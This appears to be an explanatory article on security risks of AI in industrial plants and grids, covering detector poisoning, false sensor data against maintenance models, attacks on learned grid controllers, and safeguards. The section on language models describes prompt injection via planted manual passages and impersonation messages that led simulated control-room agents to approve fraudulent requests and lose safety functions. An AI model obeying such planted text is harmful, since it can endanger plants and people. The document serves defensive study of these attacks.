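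This arithmetic doesn't fully explain PCA's stability at 10% contamination, where the standard deviation should rise by about a third by the same calculation. It probably helped that Ozbek and colleagues gave every contaminated detector a new alarm threshold, chosen using clean data in which the attacks were correctly labelled. If contamination lowers all the scores by a similar amount, a lower threshold can compensate. But no threshold can separate attacks from normal operation when both get the same score, as can happen with the nearest-neighbour detector.

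PCA's robustness also has limits. Ozbek and colleagues did not tailor their contamination to any detector, but they cite earlier work in which Rubinstein and others distorted PCA detectors with data designed for that purpose.

### How the test may exaggerate the collapse

SWaT records its sensors every second, and consecutive records are often almost identical. For most of the detectors, Ozbek and colleagues randomly divided individual records into training, calibration and test sets. One second of an attack could therefore be injected into the training data while the next second was in the test set. The detector then had to recognise an attack record after learning a near-copy of it as normal.

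*ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of research on industrial control systems (ICS), calls random splitting a recurring weakness in the field. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) calls the problem "adjacency leakage" and applies stricter tests, such as training on earlier records and testing on later ones.

One very long attack makes the problem worse. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) found that it lasted 598 minutes, while every other SWaT attack lasted less than 30. It accounts for about 65% of all attack records, according to *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024). If 500 attack records were injected at random, about 325 would come from this attack and 175 from the other 35 attacks, an average of five each, which is enough to defeat a fifth-neighbour rule.

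The LSTM autoencoder's test was stricter because its normal data stayed in time order. But its injected records came from the same random selection of attack data, so they could belong to the same attacks as its test records. Its fall to 0.440 may therefore be exaggerated too.

It is unclear how much of the collapse would remain in a fairer test, such as one that injects records from some attacks and tests the detectors on different ones. I expect the damage would be much smaller, at least when the contamination is accidental and comes from a single old incident. But an attacker who deliberately plants records resembling the attack they intend to carry out would create these near-copies.

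SWaT may also make simple detectors look better than they are. *PATH* (2024) reports that a single sensor is enough to find 65% of the anomalous moments. *Position* (2024) argues that researchers should stop using SWaT as a benchmark because it is flawed and unreliable. PCA's good balance of accuracy and stability might not carry over to a plant where attacks are subtler.

### Why an intruder would bother with the model

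Someone who can falsify a tank's level sensor can already make the tank overflow, so many intruders probably have no reason to fool a detector as well. The attackers who disabled controllers at US water utilities in July 2026 had no need to fool a model. But concluding that fooling a detector is always pointless would conflate three kinds of access.

**Access to the process** means being able to command equipment or falsify the readings that a PLC acts on. This is enough to cause damage, though often not quickly. In the Tennessee Eastman simulation, the attacker had to falsify a sensor's readings for about two to three hours to force a shutdown. An early alarm gives operators a chance to intervene, so an attacker with this access can still gain a lot by silencing the detector.

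**Access to the monitoring data** means being able to change what the PLCs report to SCADA and the detector. Erba and colleagues assume the attacker has this access. The attacker can use it to hide damage they are causing by another route, but not to open a valve.

An attacker could reach **stored training data** through a data historian, a shared folder or a contractor's laptop. Tampering with this data, like feeding false weather data to a demand forecast, requires no control of the plant's equipment, and the attacker could do it months in advance. The tampering does no physical harm by itself, but the detector may later miss an attack, or a fault that resembles one.

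A single foothold can sometimes give an attacker more than one kind of access. In the studies by Kravchik and colleagues, the same false sensor values reach both the PLC and the detector's training data. The attacker still has to keep control of the sensor through several rounds of retraining, which an intruder in a hurry is unlikely to do.

### Protecting the training data

**Authenticated sensors** let the receiving system check that nobody has changed a reading on its way from the sensor. Erba and colleagues expect full authentication to prevent their attack at the plant, but also to burden normal operations. Much industrial equipment is decades old and doesn't support it. Authentication wouldn't catch false readings from a sensor that someone had tampered with, or later edits to the archive.

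**Data provenance** covers that last gap. It is a record of where each piece of data came from, who changed it and what the plant was doing at the time. Comparing SWaT's first recording with a maintenance log would have shown that the tank was being drained. Checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents, can reveal later edits if the operator stores the codes separately from the file.

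**Clean calibration data** lets engineers check a retrained detector. They should keep this data out of routine retraining and include examples of attacks as well as normal operation. Testing on normal data alone could miss the poisoning that Kravchik and colleagues describe, because the attacker avoids causing alarms on that data. If a detector caught a test attack before retraining but misses it afterward, engineers can keep the old version while they investigate. However, few plants have recorded attacks to use.

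*Training on altered attacks* is another option, but the evidence for it is thin. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, report 95% accuracy on SWaT's attack data, but labelling every record "normal" would score 88%. They also made their training examples by altering records from the same attacks they tested on.

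**Simpler detectors** look like a sensible choice where an operator can't confirm that archived training data is clean. PCA trained in 1.5 seconds on SWaT, compared with 264 seconds for the nearest-neighbour detector, and it tolerated contamination far better. But it missed 31% of attack records even with clean training data, while the LSTM autoencoder missed 20%.

An operator could run two different detectors and respond to an alarm from either. Kravchik and colleagues tried this on artificial signals, with one detector examining short sequences and the other longer ones. For the largest attack tested, poisoning the detectors separately took 8 and 5 stretches of false data, while poisoning both together took 62.

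Lower alarm thresholds also made poisoning harder. On SWaT, the threshold could fall from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms, but a full-sized plant may vary more than a testbed. In the live test by Erba and colleagues, their detector raised two false alarms in seven hours of normal operation, or about seven a day, even without a second detector or greater sensitivity.

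## Predictive maintenance and automatic control: when a model's output leads to action

An alarm from an attack detector usually starts an investigation. A maintenance model's output can lead to a repair or leave a failing machine running, and a learned controller can switch a power line without human involvement.

### Estimating how long a machine will last

A worn bearing usually vibrates more and runs hotter than a new one. Maintenance models use vibration and temperature readings to estimate a machine's remaining useful life, which is how long it can keep working before it needs repair or replacement. A plant can then service machines when they need it instead of at fixed intervals.

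To train such a model, engineers collect readings from machines that ran until they failed. If an engine failed after 192 hours, its readings from hour 150 get the label 42. The model learns a function:

R̂(t) = f(x(t − L + 1), …, x(t))

Here x(t) is the set of sensor readings at time t, L is the number of time steps the model takes as input, and R̂(t) is the estimated remaining life. Training adjusts f to bring the estimates as close as possible to the labels.

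*Multi-Agent System-driven Digital Twins for predictive maintenance* (2026) describes another method, which uses an autoencoder, the kind of network that many attack detectors use to rebuild normal readings. As a bearing wears, its readings become less normal and the rebuilding error grows. If the error has risen from 0.2 to 0.5 in 60 days and earlier bearings failed at about 0.8, this one has about 60 days left at the same rate. The error grows this steadily when the load is constant, so remaining life would be harder to estimate for a pump whose load changes every hour.

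### False readings from three sensors

Mode, Calyam and Hoque (2019) ran an early test of false sensor data against these models in *False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things and Deep Learning*. They used NASA's turbofan dataset, a popular set of simulated jet-engine records with 21 sensors. The attacker altered three of the sensors from cycle 130, when wear typically begins to show. (A cycle is about an hour of flight.) The test covered the 37 engines with records longer than 130 cycles.

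The most accurate of three neural networks had a typical error of 5.36 cycles on clean data and 43.8 cycles when the false readings continued to the end of the record. The least accurate network's error rose from 7.50 to 139.15 cycles. An attack that lasted only 20 cycles raised the most accurate network's error to 19.30 cycles. In one engine, the effect took more than 45 cycles to disappear, probably because the network uses readings from the last 80 cycles, which still included the false ones.

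The error was dangerous because it overestimated the engine's remaining life. In the engine that Mode and colleagues examined closely, the best network's estimate jumped to around 200 cycles when the attack began, while the true remaining life continued to fall below 100, so the engine would have looked healthy to a maintenance engineer.

The false readings differed from the true ones by only 0.01–0.05%, or at most 0.3 degrees for a temperature of 600 degrees. Many industrial sensors in ordinary use are less accurate than that, so a model this sensitive might well give poor estimates even without an attacker. In *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)*, Mode and Hoque (2020) went on to choose the changes deliberately instead of at random, and found that false readings designed for one network often misled others too.

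A more recent experiment, also run offline on simulated engines, pushed the estimates the other way. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) added one fixed pattern of small changes to the turbofan readings. A simple decision rule then ordered immediate maintenance for 70% of the readings from healthy engines.

Sudden jumps like these should be fairly easy to catch, because a worn engine does not recover by itself or lose half its remaining life overnight. Arunkumar and colleagues compare each new estimate with the same engine's recent ones and refer impossible jumps to a person. An attacker who shifts the readings slowly can still evade this check, just as gradual poisoning can evade a detector that keeps retraining.

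### Too early or too late

In their guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC describe a fictional company that wants an AI system to detect possible failures of an industrial generator 30 days in advance. The company hopes to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. Thirty days would give staff time to order parts and plan the shutdown, but signs of wear are usually fainter that long before a failure.

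The example lists only one maintenance risk, that the company could replace equipment too early. A missed failure is probably worse, at least if the company has stopped regular inspections because it trusts the model. Replacing a part early wastes some of its life, along with labour and production time, but replacing it too late can stop a whole assembly line or, in an aircraft, kill people.

Arunkumar and colleagues assume that needless maintenance costs $200 and a missed failure $50,000. If maintenance reliably prevents the failure, it is worth doing whenever

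p × 50,000 > 200

where p is the probability that the machine will otherwise fail. That works out at p > 0.4%, so a plant with these costs should accept a great many false alarms.

A plant that uses predictive maintenance will probably get false alarms. In a hypothetical plant with 1,000 machines, 10 will fail. The model catches 9 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, or about 50. Only 9 of its 59 alarms, about 15%, are right. For this reason, CISA and ASD's ACSC tell operators to compare false alarms with the base rate of real faults.

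Whether 15% is good enough depends on what it costs to service a machine. The table shows two servicing prices, with the cost of a failure still at $50,000. The $10,000 price is also illustrative.

| Policy | Machines serviced | Failures | Total cost at $200 per service | Total cost at $10,000 per service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for machines to fail | 0 | 10 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Act on every alarm | 59 | 1 | about $62,000 | $640,000 |
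| Service every machine | 1,000 | 0 | $200,000 | $10,000,000 |

The same model saves a lot of money at $200 and loses money at $10,000, with break-even at roughly $7,600. Above that price, the plant would do better to inspect a flagged machine cheaply before replacing anything.

An attacker who hid three failing machines from the model would cost the operator about $150,000. Making the model flag 70% of the healthy machines would cost the operator about $139,000, at $200 per machine. It would also delay repairs to the machines that really are about to fail, because no crew could service nearly 700 machines at once.

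### Controllers that learn by trial and error

People have time to check a maintenance model's prediction before acting on it. Researchers are also developing controllers that choose actions for the grid. They often use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions in a simulator and learns which ones earn the most reward. For a grid controller, the reward might reflect how well it keeps power flowing without overloading any lines. One of the controller's main actions is to change how lines connect inside a substation, which redirects power away from an overloaded line.

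Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, disturbed the readings that such a controller receives but left the simulated grid unchanged. The grid was a standard test network with 14 connection points. They averaged the results over 35 runs of up to 8,064 five-minute steps (28 days).

They tried three kinds of disturbance:

- Random faults set a reading to zero or scaled it by a random amount, for about half an hour on average.
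- A calculated attack changed readings by up to 10% at every step, to make the controller's best action look worse.
- A trained attacker, itself a reinforcement-learning program, learned when to strike and which readings to change.

Under the first two, the controller's reward and the time before the grid failed mostly stayed above 90% of normal, though the controller needed more actions to achieve this under random faults. Under the trained attacker, both fell below 30% of normal, so a grid that would otherwise have run for 20 days would have failed in less than six.

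The trained attacker changed only about 53 of every 1,000 decisions, so timing seems to matter a lot. But it also had stronger tools than the calculated attack, since it could set readings to zero or replace them with very large numbers. A control room's ordinary data checks might reject such values. The attacker learned by practising against the controller, which would be hard to do unnoticed on a live grid.

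Tjhay and colleagues intend the controller to advise a human dispatcher, but their simulation did not include a dispatcher who could reject a strange recommendation. The 2025 survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* also found that learned controllers struggle against adversaries, and calls the gap between these test networks and real grids a significant challenge.

Grid operators may not need to take this risk yet. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) presents a controller that relies on conventional optimisation and short simulations of what will happen next. It completed 189 of 208 simulated test scenarios in a 2026 grid-control competition, and adding learned components brought no statistically detectable benefit. The controller's own simulations ignore unannounced outages, however, which is a weakness.

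### Language models in the control room

Attackers can also influence language models through text, without tampering with sensors. Arunkumar and colleagues tested a maintenance agent that reads engine data, looks up procedures in a set of manuals and issues work orders. They planted passages in the manuals that told the agent what to decide, which is a form of prompt injection. Without any defence, the agent made the decision the attacker wanted in 39% of cases.

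That agent used a fairly small model, and 68% of its decisions were wrong even with clean manuals and data. Giving it an explicit decision rule lowered the attack's success rate to 29%. A more capable agent might do better, but an agent that reliably follows written procedures is vulnerable when someone has tampered with them.

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) put a team of five agents in charge of a simulated nuclear power plant. The agents played a control-room crew, including a senior operator and a safety adviser. The attacker sent up to ten messages in a session while posing as, for example, a manager, a regulator or a supplier. A session counted as a successful attack only if the plant lost one of six critical safety functions, so the result did not depend on anyone's opinion of what the agents wrote.

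Lee and colleagues replayed the same 149 attack sessions against four models. Depending on the model, between 8.7% and 12.1% of sessions ended with the loss of a safety function. In a larger and somewhat different set of sessions, the attacking program wrote new messages for each of two models, and about 24% and 38% of sessions ended with such a loss. Replayed attacks may therefore understate what a persistent attacker could do.

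A third of the replayed sessions defeated at least one model, but none defeated all four. Extra safeguards had uneven effects. In one setup, adding the safety adviser cut the attack success rate from 20.8% to 1.4% with one model but raised it from 33.3% to 43.1% with another, whose adviser approved many of the fraudulent requests. Each setup ran with a single random seed, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

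The plant was a text simulation with simplified physics, and a fixed set of rules stood in for the human who approved important actions. The models were small, and stronger ones have come out since. Larger models may do better. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, found that in a simulated local grid, a planted note led a small model to approve 2 of 29 unsafe requests, a mid-sized one to approve 1 and the largest to approve none. With so few cases, the difference could easily be chance.

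None of this gives much reason to doubt the judgement of CISA and ASD's ACSC that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions. That judgement is based on the models' unreliability, so it would apply even if nobody attacked a plant.

### What each safeguard covers

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend several safeguards that limit the damage when a model is wrong. They work against different problems:

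| Safeguard | What it protects against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Send data out of OT, with no standing connection back | An intruder using the AI system as a route into the plant | Staff act on a bad recommendation |
| Hard operating limits | Extreme commands, whatever caused them | A harmful command within the limits |
| Fallback to conventional or manual control | A model that fails or becomes too inaccurate | Nobody notices that the model is wrong |
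| Human approval | A strange command or recommendation | The person is rushed, tired of alarms or looking at the same false data |

The first safeguard suits the fictional generator well. The plant can send copies of its sensor readings to a maintenance model in the office network, and a person can schedule the repair. The model would have no connection for sending commands to the plant, so an intruder who took complete control of it still couldn't use it to stop the generator. A model that controls equipment can't be fully protected this way, because its commands have to reach the plant. That seems a good reason to use models only for advice unless automatic control brings a clear benefit.

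Operating limits matter most for the models that need such a path. Suppose a learned controller runs a pump that empties a tank. A float switch can cut the pump's power when the water gets too low, whatever the controller commands. The switch should not depend on the level sensor the controller uses, because a single false reading could then defeat both. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest using alternative sensors as points where a person can step in.

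The guidance advises operators to decide in advance how poor a model's output may get before the plant returns to its non-AI system. It also recommends logging the model's inputs and outputs and watching for outliers in its predictions. For the generator, a predicted remaining life that jumped from 40 days to 200 overnight would be a good reason to switch back to scheduled inspections.

### How much a human can catch

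Human approval seems the most reassuring of these safeguards, but it works best when there is plenty of time. A technician with 30 days' warning can inspect the generator, measure its vibration with a separate instrument and ask a colleague. Tjhay and colleagues describe a dispatcher who checks the grid every five minutes, which leaves time to refuse an odd recommendation but perhaps not to investigate it. Equipment that disconnects a faulty power line has to act in a fraction of a second, which is too fast for a human to approve.

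Alarm fatigue is a problem even when there is time. In the example with 1,000 machines, the first ten alarms a technician checks have about a one in six chance of all being false. Someone who has opened ten healthy machines in a row may not look carefully at the eleventh. CISA and ASD's ACSC want false alarms to be rare and alarms to come with enough context to act on. Raising the alarm threshold would make false alarms rarer, but the model would probably miss more failures.

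Human approval and manual fallback are both less reliable when operators lose their skills. An operator who hasn't run a treatment works by hand for three years may approve a bad command because it doesn't look wrong, and may then struggle to take over. The guidance recommends training staff to check a model's output against other evidence, including separate temperature sensors and their own senses. Regular practice without the model would also help, though it takes staff time and the plant loses the model's benefits during the practice.

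### Matching the controls to the consequences

Applying every safeguard to every model would be expensive and, for many models, pointless. In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory report on electricity transmission and distribution, Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) propose choosing controls according to what happens if the model fails. A utility can automate customer energy reports fairly freely, since a mistake results in a confusing report. For systems that disconnect equipment on their own, they say a utility may need a hybrid design, with a fallback and set conditions for manual control.

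This also helps when a decision must be made too quickly for a human to approve it, because the human can decide beforehand when the model may act and when conventional equipment takes over. Because the consequences depend on how the model is used as well as on the model itself, the same remaining-life estimate deserves much stricter checks for a town's only pump than for one of six.

Small utilities may find this hard because, as Stewart and colleagues point out, they often buy AI inside a finished product and lack the bargaining power to have it changed. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise buyers to insist on control over when AI features are on or off, but a rural cooperative may have to accept the product as it is or go without it.

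Stewart and colleagues reported in September 2025 that the electricity sector had no widespread regulation of AI, and they expected standards to lag behind adoption. In April 2026, NIST published a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile of its AI Risk Management Framework. The note outlines the planned profile and sets no requirements. The framework is voluntary, so a utility would have to follow even the finished profile only if a regulator or contract required it.
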